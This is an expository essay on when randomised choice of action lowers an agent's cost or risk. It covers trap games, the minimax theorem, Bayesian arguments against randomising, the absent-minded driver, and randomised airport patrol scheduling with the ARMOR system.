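# When randomness in an agent's choice of action makes it safer

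## Fixed and random choice, and who sets the costs

In randomised choice, a random device, such as a coin or a random number generator, determines which action an agent takes. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a machine. For example, a tax office may pick returns to audit by lottery. The alternative is a fixed rule, under which the agent takes the same action whenever the same situation comes up.

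*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) traces the modern form of the best-known arguments for randomising to Émile Borel's work on games in 1923, William Thompson's on learning by trial and error in 1933, and Ronald Fisher's on the design of experiments in 1935. Many decision theorists still find it odd to base a serious decision on a coin toss. Icard opens with a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty crossing and wonders whether a patrol officer is watching. The driver can stop, drive through, or toss a coin to decide. If the officer's location has nothing to do with how this driver behaves, it is hard to see what the toss could add. But if the officer has studied the driver's habits and waits where they are worst, having no habit might help. Much of the dispute over randomising depends on whether the agent's circumstances respond to its habits in this way.

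### Policies, draws and costs

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation. Under a deterministic policy, which game theorists call a pure strategy, the agent always takes the same action in the same situation. A randomised policy, or mixed strategy, gives each action a probability, and the agent draws an action according to those probabilities every time it meets the situation. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, in medicine, this means two patients in the same condition may get different treatments, which a doctor may find hard to explain.

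One can always rewrite a randomised policy as a deterministic one that takes the draw, the single outcome of the random device, as an extra input. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses the formula *a* = *f*(*z*, *ε*), where *a* is the action, *z* is the information the agent acts on and *ε* is external noise. The same *z* and *ε* always produce the same *a*, so an engineer who logs the noise can replay the robot's behaviour exactly. The formula also covers AI models that sample their output at a "temperature", a setting that controls how evenly the sampling spreads over the options. Someone who knows *f* and *z* can work out the probability of each action, but must also learn the secret, *ε*, to work out which one the agent takes.

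The realised cost of a policy is the cost of the action the agent draws. The expected cost is the average cost of the possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. If one action costs 0 and another costs 10, and the agent draws the second with probability 0.1, the expected cost is 1, although the realised cost is always either 0 or 10.

### One trap among *n* actions

Suppose an agent must take one of *n* actions that all look alike. Exactly one is a trap, which costs 1, and the others cost 0, so the expected cost is the probability of choosing the trap. We can compare an agent that always takes the first action with one that takes each action with probability 1/*n*.

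| How the trap gets its place | Chance that a fixed choice hits it | Chance that a uniform draw hits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance places it, with every action equally likely | 1/*n* | 1/*n* |
| An adversary places it, knowing the policy but not the draw | 1 | 1/*n* |
| An adversary places it after seeing the draw | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the agent's policy doesn't affect its chance of hitting the trap. If the policy has probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, that chance is *p*₁/*n* + … + *p*ₙ/*n*, which is always 1/*n* because the *p*'s add up to 1.

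In the middle row, the adversary reads the policy and puts the trap under the most likely action, so the agent's expected cost is its largest action probability *p*. The *n* probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/*n*, and it equals 1/*n* only when they are all equal. The uniform draw therefore has a lower expected cost than any other policy, including the fixed choice. With ten actions, it cuts the chance of harm from certainty under the fixed choice to one in ten.

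In the bottom row the random device is useless, because the adversary waits for its result.

The entries in the middle row are examples of worst-case expected cost, the highest expected cost that an adversary who knows the policy can impose. The adversary may be a real opponent, but often it is only a stand-in for the worst case. Grand-Clément calls it "Nature". An analyst who is unsure how the world responds to actions lists every response that is plausible given the data, then judges each policy by the response that gives it the highest expected cost. This provides a guarantee that holds for every response on the list.

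### What the adversary sees

Computer scientists classify adversaries by how much they see of an algorithm's random draws. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, set out the standard terms for algorithms that must answer each request without knowing the next. An oblivious adversary, the middle row of the table, chooses every request in advance. It may know the whole algorithm, but it sees none of the draws. An adaptive adversary chooses each new request after seeing the algorithm's answers to the earlier ones.

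That does not always put the adversary in the bottom row, because it sees past draws but not the next one. Suppose the agent plays the trap game for many rounds, and the adversary places a new trap before each draw. If the agent draws afresh every time, knowing the earlier draws doesn't help the adversary, and each trap still catches the agent with probability 1/*n*. But if the agent draws once and sticks to the result, the adversary learns in the first round where to put every later trap. Randomising can also fail when the cost of a draw is not settled until after the agent has made it. Ben-David and colleagues construct a game in which the cost of the algorithm's first answer depends on the adversary's second request, and an adaptive adversary chooses that request after seeing the answer. They prove that an adversary with enough power of this kind can cancel the whole advantage of randomising.

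These distinctions disappear when the policy is deterministic. Anyone who knows the rule can compute all of its answers beforehand and learns nothing more by watching them, and the fixed choice has a 1 in both of the lower rows.

An adversary of either sort need not be hostile, or even a person. An oblivious one can be a map, which stays the same whatever random choices an explorer makes. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (Baligács, Hazła and Volk, 2026) studies an explorer who must visit every stop on an unknown ring of roads and return to the start, and who learns a road's length only on reaching one of its ends. No fixed rule can guarantee a tour shorter than about 1.366 times the shortest possible, but the paper's randomised rule produces tours with an expected length of at most 1.315 times the shortest. This modest gain is the first proved for the problem. For the adaptive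 sort, Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a website that keeps adjusting its layout. Users get used to the new design and come to dislike the old one, so how well a layout does tomorrow depends on which one the site showed today.

Total cost over a long sequence is a poor measure of how well an agent chose, because a hard sequence raises every agent's cost. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the cost of the best choice in hindsight, usually the best single action repeated in every round. Suppose that in each of *T* rounds, an adversary who knows the agent's deterministic policy places the trap under the agent's next action. The agent's total cost is *T*. At least one of the *n* available actions has the trap under it in no more than *T*/*n* rounds, so the regret is at least *T* − *T*/*n*. With two actions, this is half the rounds, which matches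 the bound for deterministic forecasters that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) state in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. Varying the choice based on past rounds does not help the agent if the adversary can compute the rule it follows.

Hindsight is less reliable against an adaptive adversary, which sets costs in response to what the agent does. Slivkins points out that an action that looks best on the recorded costs might have looked bad had the agent played it all along.

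### The minimax theorem

In 1928 John von Neumann proved a theorem about two-player games in which each player has finitely many actions and one player's loss is the other's gain. Every such game has a value, *V*. One player has a randomised policy that keeps their expected loss to at most *V*, whatever the other does. The other player has a randomised policy that guarantees an expected gain of at least *V*, whatever the first does.

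Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, illustrate it with a betting game. Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. Chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. Hider's losses are:

| | Chooser picks left | Chooser picks right |
|---|---|---|
| One coin in the left hand | 1 | 0 |
| Two coins in the right hand | 0 | 2 |

If Hider must use a fixed choice, the best he can do is always use the left hand, which guarantees a loss of at most 1. If he instead uses the left hand with probability *y*, his expected loss is *y* if Chooser picks left and 2(1 − *y*) if she picks right. The larger of these two is smallest when they are equal, at *y* = 2/3, where his expected loss is 2/3. Chooser can guarantee an average gain of 2/3, wherever the coins are, by picking left with probability 2/3. Neither player can guarantee a better average, so the value of the game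 is 2/3.

Hider's guarantee holds against every reply, even from a Chooser who knows his probabilities, so he can announce them. In *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem*, Roth (2017) finds it remarkable that announcing first is no disadvantage. In *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, Kandasamy explains that a player who has to announce first will pick the policy with the best worst case, which he calls the safe strategy. He then uses von Neumann's theorem to show that this policy does exactly as well as the player could have done by moving second.

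Hider can announce the probabilities, but he needs to keep the result of the draw secret. If Chooser learns the result, he takes the coins every time. Hider then loses one coin with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3, an average of 4/3. That is worse than always using his left hand and announcing it, which would lose him only one coin each time.

The trap game has value 1/*n*, and the top two rows of its table show the two halves of the theorem. An adversary who places the trap uniformly at random guarantees an expected loss of 1/*n* against every policy, and an agent that chooses uniformly at random has an expected loss of at most 1/*n* wherever the trap is.

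Randomising does not improve the guarantee in every game. In some games each player has a single action that does as well as any mixture, which Karlin and Peres call a saddle point. If the trap game had one more action that caused no loss and that the adversary could not trap, the agent should take it every time. The limit to finitely many actions also matters. If two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, a player who announces a mixed strategy first will nearly always lose, because the other can name a number that the strategy will almost never reach.

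### Noise, error and exploration

An agent can be unpredictable by accident. Suppose it intends to take the first action in the trap game but slips and takes another one time in twenty. An adversary who knows this puts the trap under the first action and catches the agent 95 per cent of the time. The uniform draw protects the agent because it was designed to make every action equally likely. Slips change the agent's action only occasionally, and nobody has chosen which action results, so it may be one that no sensible agent would take.

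The source of the randomness also matters. Icard observes that fooling an opponent requires unpredictability, while assigning patients in a medical trial requires a source uncorrelated with their traits. Choosing by whether a clock's second hand shows an odd or even number works for some purposes, but an opponent with a watch could predict the choice.

An agent explores when it tries an uncertain option to learn about it, like a diner who passes over the reliable dish because another may be better (Icard's example). Agents often explore by choosing at random, but they do not have to. A standard method called UCB ("upper confidence bound") scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has tried it, then picks the option with the highest score. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) points out that because UCB involves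 no randomness, it may suffer heavy regret against an adversary even though it explores.

An example from Grand-Clément contains both motives and lets us measure their effects separately. An agent repeatedly returns to a starting point where one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. An adversary decides which is which once, before the first visit. Among policies that ignore the past, the best one tosses a fair coin on every visit, so it ends up in the bad state half the time. A better policy tosses the coin only on the first visit, observes the result, and takes the good action from then on. Over ten visits, the first policy has five bad outcomes on average and the second has 0.5. An agent with a fixed first choice would learn just as much from the result, but the adversary could make that first visit bad for certain, for a total of one bad outcome. Observing and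 remembering the first result therefore accounts for 4 of the 4.5 bad outcomes avoided, and the coin accounts for the other 0.5.

### Three meanings of "safer"

One policy can be safer than another in three senses. It can have a lower expected cost, given some view of how likely the various costs are. It can have a lower worst-case expected cost. Or it can have a smaller chance of disaster, meaning a realised cost above the level the agent can tolerate. In the trap game the expected cost equals the chance of disaster, which keeps the arithmetic simple but obscures that the three measures can rank policies differently.

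Suppose an agent has three actions and good grounds to think that the trap lies under the first with probability 0.7, the second with 0.2 and the third with 0.1. Always taking the third action has an expected cost of 0.1, while a uniform draw has an expected cost of 1/3. By the first meaning, the fixed choice is much safer, and the same reasoning leads to the Bayesian argument that an agent with settled beliefs never needs to randomize. By the second meaning, the uniform draw is safer, because if an adversary has put the trap under the third action, the fixed choice costs 1 and the draw's expected cost is still 1/3.

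The coin game shows how the second meaning differs from the third. Suppose Hider can afford to lose one coin but would be ruined by losing two. Using his left hand with probability 2/3, instead of always using it, lowers his worst-case expected loss from 1 coin to 2/3 of a coin. But if Chooser always picks right, this random choice ruins Hider with probability 1/3 in each game. Always using his left hand would never ruin him.

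## An agent with settled beliefs gains nothing from a coin

Bayesian decision theory, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, is the main source of doubt about randomising. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every state the world might be in, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. It also gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Choosing by coin toss never gives such an agent a higher expected utility than the best fixed choice.

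### The proof

Write *p*(*s*) for the probability of state *s*, and *U*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of taking action *a* in that state. The expected utility of the action is

*EU*(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*).

A randomised policy draws each action *a* with some probability *δ*(*a*), whatever the state. Its expected utility is therefore

*EU*(*δ*) = Σₐ *δ*(*a*) *EU*(*a*).

The *δ*'s add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the actions. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the best action does at least as well as the policy. If the policy gives any probability to a worse action, it does worse than the best action.

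Suppose the driver at the empty crossing has a 0.1 probability of meeting a patrol officer, a ticket costs 20, and stopping costs 1.1 in time, fuel and wear. Driving through has an expected cost of 2, so the driver should stop. Deciding by a fair coin has an expected cost of 1.55, because the driver takes the worse option half the time. A coin with a different bias has a different expected cost, still between 1.1 and 2.

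If the probability of an officer were 0.055, both options would cost 1.1 on average, and so would choosing between them with a coin of any bias. The driver may then toss a coin, but has no reason to. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, notes that a coin doesn't even help to break the tie, because a driver who could not choose between two equally good options now has infinitely many, one for each possible bias of the coin.

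Choosing at random doesn't help such an agent even when what it is predicting is random. In *Lawful Uncertainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, describes psychology experiments from the late 1950s in which people guessed the colour of the next card. Seventy per cent of the cards were blue, the rest were red, and the order was random. Someone who always guesses blue is right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who guesses blue at random 70 per cent of the time, and red otherwise, is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

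The proof still holds against an intelligent opponent, provided the agent has probabilities for what the opponent will do. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player thinks the other will choose rock with probability 0.34 and paper and scissors with probability 0.33 each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, always playing paper has an expected utility of 0.01, while choosing uniformly at random has 0. The proof also holds if the agent has to learn as it goes, because an "action" can be a complete plan that specifies what to do after every possible result, including when to experiment.

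### The condition for a coin to help

Icard puts the point in a more general form. Let *V*(*δ*) be the value that an agent places on policy *δ*, by any measure it likes. *V* is convex if, for any two policies and any *r* between 0 and 1,

*V*(*rδ*₁ + (1 − *r*)*δ*₂) ≤ *rV*(*δ*₁) + (1 − *r*)*V*(*δ*₂).

A measure of value is convex if a mixture of two policies is never worth more than the average of their separate values, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. Under a convex measure, no randomised policy can beat the best of the fixed actions it mixes. Expected utility is convex because it values a mixture at exactly that average. So anyone who argues that a coin is strictly better must be using a measure of value that is not convex.

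A coin can help if the agent judges its options by worst-case expected cost. In the trap game with two actions, each fixed choice has a worst-case value of −1, so their average is also −1, but a fair coin has a worst-case value of −1/2. Someone who recommends the coin for this reason can accept every step of the Bayesian proof and disagrees only about what *V* should be.

### When noise seems to help

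Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if noise improves a system, some part of the system must have been doing worse than chance, as summarised by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Worse Than Random*. Anyone who can see which part, and why, ought to be able to build a version without noise that does better still. On this argument, the Bayesian view is consistent with engineers often finding that a program works better after they add some randomness to it.

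Yudkowsky's example is a lock that opens to a sequence of four numbers, each with 20 possible values, so there are 160,000 combinations. A program that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it. A program that enters a random combination each time needs 160,000 tries on average. The random program does better only because the combination stays the same, which makes it pointless to repeat a failed guess. If the combination changed at random after every try, the two programs would do equally well. A programmer who understands this can write a program that tries the combinations in order, which takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. After 160,000 tries, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the random program hasn't opened the lock.

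In a second example, a learning program sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones but predicts blue with a probability of 90 per cent, because it adjusts itself too much after each card. Its programmer mixes randomly coloured cards into the training data until the prediction falls to 70 per cent. The random cards offset the excessive adjustment, but they might also hide a pattern in the real cards, such as seven blue and then three red. Making the adjustments smaller would solve the problem without that risk. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky applies the same suspicion of randomness to forecasting, where the dispute is about sequences of losses with no known distribution.

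The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, similarly held that for every randomised method there is a better one without randomness, though it "requires more thinking". The extra thinking is needed because the linearity proof shows that a good fixed choice exists but not how to find it. Yudkowsky accepts that the search is sometimes not worth the effort. He also makes an exception for opponents who could predict any rule the agent might follow.

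How much extra computing the search must take is a question for complexity theory. Icard reported in 2019 that most researchers believed a computer that can solve a yes-or-no problem quickly with random bits and a small chance of error can also solve it quickly without random bits. If they are right, this supports Yudkowsky's rule as far as computing time is concerned, but Icard's own objection is about memory.

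The proof assumes that the agent has a prior over the states, that its losses do not depend on how it chose its action, and that it has enough memory to carry out any plan.

### No prior

An agent that cannot put probabilities on the states cannot calculate an expected utility, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Icard's first reason to randomise starts from this case. An agent with no time left to think should take the best option it has found, even if that option involves a random draw. A footballer about to take a penalty can't work out in a few seconds what the goalkeeper expects. Choosing left or right at random gives him at least an even chance of sending the ball where the goalkeeper doesn't expect it, and he knows of no fixed choice that guarantees as much. Icard calls this reason banal but unassailable. A Bayesian can agree with it and add that more thought would have led to a fixed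 choice.

However, more thought may not help against a better player. A person who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing on average by choosing each move at random with equal probability, even if they don't know how their opponent predicts their moves. To win on average, they would need an accurate prior over the moves of an opponent who has so far outguessed them.

Programmers can lack a prior for a different reason. Someone who writes a sorting routine doesn't know which programs will use it. She could assume a certain distribution of inputs, but nobody can tell from a single input whether it came from that distribution. Every program that calls the routine would therefore have to control the distribution of the inputs it passes to the routine, and probably of those it receives. A routine that works on any input avoids this problem, but requiring one means adopting a worst-case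 standard, under which random choices can help.

In one of Icard's examples, a restaurant owner wants to know how many different people visited during the year but has no room to keep a list. The owner can randomly pick a formula that turns each customer's identity into a number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits don't change the smallest number, because the same customer always gets the same number. With 999 different customers, the smallest number is 1/1000 on average, so dividing 1 by it gives a rough estimate of how many there were. No deterministic method with so little memory gives even an approximate answer for every possible sequence of customers.

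Icard counts this as a benefit of randomising with limited memory, but the memory limit only partly explains it. The owner picks the formula once, at the start. If the owner had a prior over sequences of customers, the linearity proof would apply to that choice, and some fixed formula would do as well on average as a random one. The owner needs the random choice because the method has to work for any sequence of customers.

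Bayesians object to agents who strictly prefer a coin toss. Zollman points out that such an agent is worse off, by its own standards, as soon as it sees how the coin landed. The footballer whose coin lands on "left" now has a fixed choice with no guarantee, and would rather toss again. Agents who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one can have the same problem. A Bayesian never does, because a Bayesian tosses a coin only between equally good options.

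### When the way of choosing affects the result

The proof assumes that *p*(*s*) stays the same whichever policy the agent adopts. That assumption fails if an adversary reads the policy before placing the trap, and Icard accepts that randomising then has an obvious advantage.

In an extreme case that philosophers call Death in Damascus, an oracle predicts whether a traveller will go to Aleppo or Damascus and sends Death to meet her there. If she simply picks a city, she dies. If she tosses a coin, and the oracle can foresee the toss but not the result, she survives with probability 1/2. Zollman argues that the traveller needs the oracle to be uncertain about her destination, and has no interest in being uncertain about it herself. Tossing a coin happens to be the only way she can make the oracle uncertain in the story.

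In poker, a player can keep an opponent uncertain without a coin. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed this in 1949 for a game in which each player sees only their own card, and Zollman gives a simpler version. Each player puts in $1. The responder's card, a number between 0 and 1, lies face up. The bettor's card is equally likely to be any number in that range, and only he can see it. He can bet another $2, and the responder can match the bet or give up the pot. The higher card wins. If the responder's card is 0.6, the bettor should bet whenever his card is higher and bluff with a third of the lower cards. He could choose when to bluff at random, but he could also follow a fixed rule of bluffing with every card below 0.2 and never with a card from 0.2 to 0.6. Even if the responder knows this rule, she can't tell whether a given bet is a bluff, because she can't see his card.

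How a researcher assigns treatments can also affect whether an experiment convinces other people. Savage suggested that the need for randomisation might arise because "more than one person is ordinarily concerned" with an investigation. *A Bayesian Argument in Favor of Randomization* (Swijtink, 1982) quotes Savage's remark that only a naive use of the theory makes randomisation worthless to statistics. Swijtink's dissertation, *Randomization in Experimental Design* (1982), argues that how a researcher allocated treatments is itself relevant information. A reader could have good reason to trust one trial more than another even if both gave the same treatments to the same patients.

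Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. Randomising is never strictly the best design for an experimenter who cares only about expected utility under her own prior. It can be strictly best if she must also satisfy an audience with different priors, gives that audience enough weight and has a large sample. The model assumes that, for any fixed allocation, a sceptic could hold beliefs that would leave the main question open even after the results came in.

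Randomization can also protect a third party from the experimenter. *In Defense of Randomization*, by Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern, describes a decision-maker who must draw a conclusion from data on one of two patients. The decision-maker's expected utility is 0.175 if the researcher picks the more convenient patient, such as one well enough to come to the clinic, and 0.25 if the researcher has to pick at random. It is also 0.25 if the decision-maker names the patient in advance, so the random draw helps only when someone with other interests would otherwise choose.

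### When the agent forgets

A commenter on MinibearRex's post repeats a quip that randomness is like poison, which can benefit you only if you use it on others. Another replies that if your memory is imperfect, your past and future selves count as others. This reply is close to Icard's second reason to randomise, which requires no opponent and applies even to an agent with a perfectly good prior.

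The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a road with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area (utility 0), and the second leads home (utility 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (utility 1). The exits look identical, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

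If he continues at each exit with probability *p*, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected utility is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3.

| Policy at each exit | Dangerous area | Home | Motel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exit with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
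| Exit with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |

No fixed rule can take him home, because he has to pass one exit and take the other, and a fixed rule makes him do the same thing at both. If he randomizes separately at each exit, he will sometimes get the right combination. A single coin toss in the bar, which he then obeys at both exits, would not help, because it would only mix the first two rows of the table, and the linearity proof would apply.

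The best randomised policy raises expected utility, but it takes the driver to the dangerous area on a third of his trips, while always continuing never does. The gain is also small compared with what memory would add. A driver who could mark the dashboard as he passed the first exit would get home every time, for a utility of 4. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to find the fault and repair it, but Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no such aid.

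Ordinary forgetting is not enough to make a coin useful. Following work by Isbell in 1957, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that some fixed rule is always at least as good as any randomised one unless the agent can face two decisions, one after the other, without being able to tell them apart. They call this absent-mindedness. The agent can be one forgetful person or, on Isbell's interpretation, an organisation that gives the same instructions to many members who act at different times and can't communicate well.

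Icard argues that such situations are common. Suppose the driver from the stop-sign example will meet 35 signs, and each stop makes the car wear faster, so stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K*. The best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, which requires counting and has an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs and always stops has a cost of 28.1. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 lowers this driver's expected cost to 27.4, which recovers most of the difference.

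In another of Icard's examples, randomness helps much more. An agent watches a long series of tosses and has to guess which of two equally likely coins is producing them. The first lands heads 99 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. The agent remembers only its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess the first coin until tails comes up, and the second from then on. This rule is right 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, but only 57 per cent after 200, and by 500 it is barely better than chance, because even the first coin will have produced a tail by then. The agent does better if it also returns to guessing the first coin with a probability of about 3 per cent each time it sees heads. It is then right about 77 per cent of the time, however long the series.

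A further difficulty is that the driver may want to change his plan when he comes to an exit. Suppose he plans to exit with probability 1/3. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so when he comes to an exit, he thinks it is the first with probability 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that if he then chose a new policy for the rest of the drive, he would continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, even though his preferences are the same and he knew all along that he would come to an exit.

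In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry deny that this is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein call this assumption plausible but see no compelling reason to accept it as the only one.

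If we do accept it, the driver has no reason to abandon the original plan, because continuing and exiting have the same expected utility. Continuing from the first exit is worth 2 on average, since he will then get home with probability 1/3 and end up at the motel otherwise. Continuing from the second is worth 1. So continuing now has an expected utility of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting now has an expected utility of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. He gained from the coin in the bar, when he chose one rule for both exits, but he gains nothing from it once he is at an exit, as the Bayesian proof implies.

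## Randomising against an opponent who studies you

The Bayesian proof assumes that the agent's policy has no effect on the state of the world. Airport police can't assume this, because if they put a checkpoint on the same road every morning, someone planning an attack can watch for a few weeks and then take another road. Computer scientists call such problems security games, and since 2007 several security forces have planned patrols using methods developed to solve them.

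### The defender moves first

In a security game, a defender has several targets to protect and too few patrols to guard them all. An attacker chooses one target. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other observes it before choosing. The defender commits to a randomised policy that gives each target *t* a probability *c*ₜ of having a patrol. The attacker knows these probabilities but doesn't know where the patrols will be on the day. If the attacker chooses target *t*, the defender's expected payoff is

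*U*(*t*) = *c*ₜ × (payoff if *t* is guarded) + (1 − *c*ₜ) × (payoff if *t* is unguarded).

The attacker's expected payoff has the same form, with different numbers. The attacker goes to the target where that payoff is highest, and the defender looks for the probabilities that minimise the harm from that attack.

In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker knows the probabilities. They argue that patrols are visible, so criminals can eventually estimate their chance of meeting one in each area.

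Suppose a defender has one patrol and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 10 if A is attacked while unguarded, 4 if B is attacked while unguarded, and nothing if the attacked target is guarded. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. If the patrol guards A with probability *p* and B otherwise, the defender's expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from an attack on A and 4*p* from an attack on B.

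| Policy | Expected cost if A is attacked | Expected cost if B is attacked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always guard A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Guard each with probability 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Guard A with probability 5/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 |

The best fixed patrol guards A and loses 4. The best randomised patrol guards A with probability *p* chosen to make the expected losses at the two targets equal, so 10(1 − *p*) = 4*p* and *p* = 5/7. The attacker then has no reason to prefer either target, and the expected loss falls to 20/7, about 2.86. Guarding A more often would let the attacker do more damage at B, and guarding it less often would let the attacker do more damage at A.

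Choosing the patrol with a fair coin is worse than the best fixed patrol, because it leaves the more valuable target exposed half the time. The uniform draw was best in the trap game only because all the actions looked alike. When targets differ in value, the defender has to weight the draw.

Guarding each target in proportion to its value is not always right either. It gives the correct answer in the two-target game, since 10/(10 + 4) = 5/7. But suppose we add a target C, where an unguarded attack does 1 unit of damage. A proportional patrol then guards A with probability 2/3, and the attacker can expect to do 3.33 units of damage there. The best policy never guards C, because an attacker who can expect to do 2.86 at A or B will ignore a target where the most they can do is 1, and any time the patrol spends there is wasted.

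### Public probabilities and a secret draw

Like Hider in the coin game, the defender can publish the 5/7 probability but has to keep each day's draw secret. If the attacker learned the draw each morning, the average loss would be 5.71, which is worse than always guarding A.

The defender also has to follow the draw. Suppose an officer draws "guard B" but feels uneasy about leaving A, the more valuable target, exposed. If the officer draws again whenever this happens, the patrol will always be at A, and an attacker who has watched for long enough will go to B. Similarly, the absent-minded driver at the exit may want to abandon a plan that made sense in the bar.

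When the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, the defender's best policy is the one that von Neumann's minimax theorem describes. In other games, committing first can be an advantage. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, illustrates this with a small game in which each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower picks left | Follower picks right |
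|---|---|---|
| Leader picks top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader picks bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader does better with top whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and picks left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom, the follower picks right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to flipping a fair coin between top and bottom, the follower still does better with right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

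The leader can raise its average slightly further, to nearly 3.67, by picking top with a probability just under 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and theorists usually assume that it then makes the choice that is better for the leader, since the leader could secure that choice with a tiny change in the probabilities. They call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and both airport programs described below search for one.

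An attacker may also choose not to attack. Jain and colleagues give an example of a target where the attacker gains 30 if it is unguarded and loses 10 if it is guarded. If the target is guarded with probability *c*, the attacker's expected gain is 30 − 40*c*. An attacker who gets 0 by not attacking therefore has nothing to gain once *c* reaches 0.75, so the defender can prevent the attack without guarding the target every day.

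### ARMOR and IRIS

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) in August 2007. It chose which roads into the airport would have checkpoints and, from November 2007, which terminals bomb-sniffing dogs would patrol. By January 2009, officers at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had inspected 285,589 vehicles.

Before that, the police had planned checkpoints by hand. Pita and colleagues report that officers tended to alternate, so a checkpoint in use one day was idle the next. Jain and colleagues studied the old schedules and found that, despite some attempts at variety, no road had a checkpoint on two consecutive days. Anyone who passed a checkpoint on Monday could therefore use the same road on Tuesday without meeting one. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are bad at producing random sequences,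 and truly random ones tend to look less even than people expect. In one of two weeks that Pita and colleagues examined, ARMOR put no checkpoints on one of five roads, and in the other week it put 14 per cent of them there.

ARMOR needs four numbers for each target and each type of attacker: the payoffs to the police and to the attacker, with and without a patrol. Security experts supplied formulas for these, based on factors such as passenger numbers and the publicity an attack would bring. The program calculates the best probabilities and then draws a schedule. In an example from Pita and colleagues, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, one much less important than the others. The program might put the checkpoints on the two important roads with probability 0.7, and on each of the other two pairs with probability 0.15. The less important road then has a checkpoint 30 per cent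 of the time, and each of the others has one 85 per cent of the time.

The police don't know who might attack, so ARMOR lists several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. For example, there might be a 20 per cent chance of facing a well-financed terrorist group and an 80 per cent chance of facing an amateur. The program looks for the single randomised policy with the best average result over all the types, assuming that each type makes its own best response. The method is partly Bayesian in that it puts a prior on who the attacker is, but not on where the attacker will strike, because that depends on the policy.

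Pita and colleagues tested how much these probabilities matter. With two types of attacker, the best checkpoint probabilities hardly changed as the chance of facing one type rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The two-target game shows how this can happen. Suppose some attackers are amateurs who can reach only B. As long as the chance of facing an amateur is below 5/7, the best policy is still to guard A with probability 5/7. Above that, the best policy is to always guard B. An error in estimating the chance of facing an amateur therefore matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of this threshold.

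Officers can override ARMOR by forcing a checkpoint at a certain time and place, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a set of time slots. Pita and colleagues considered this essential, because officers may have intelligence that the program lacks. But overrides can destroy the randomness. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on the less important road in the three-road example, the checkpoints must go on the other two, and the schedule becomes completely predictable. ARMOR therefore displays a warning, which the officer can ignore, when an officer forces a combination that it would rarely choose or forbids one that it would often choose. According to Jain and colleagues, officers have in practice not changed the schedules.

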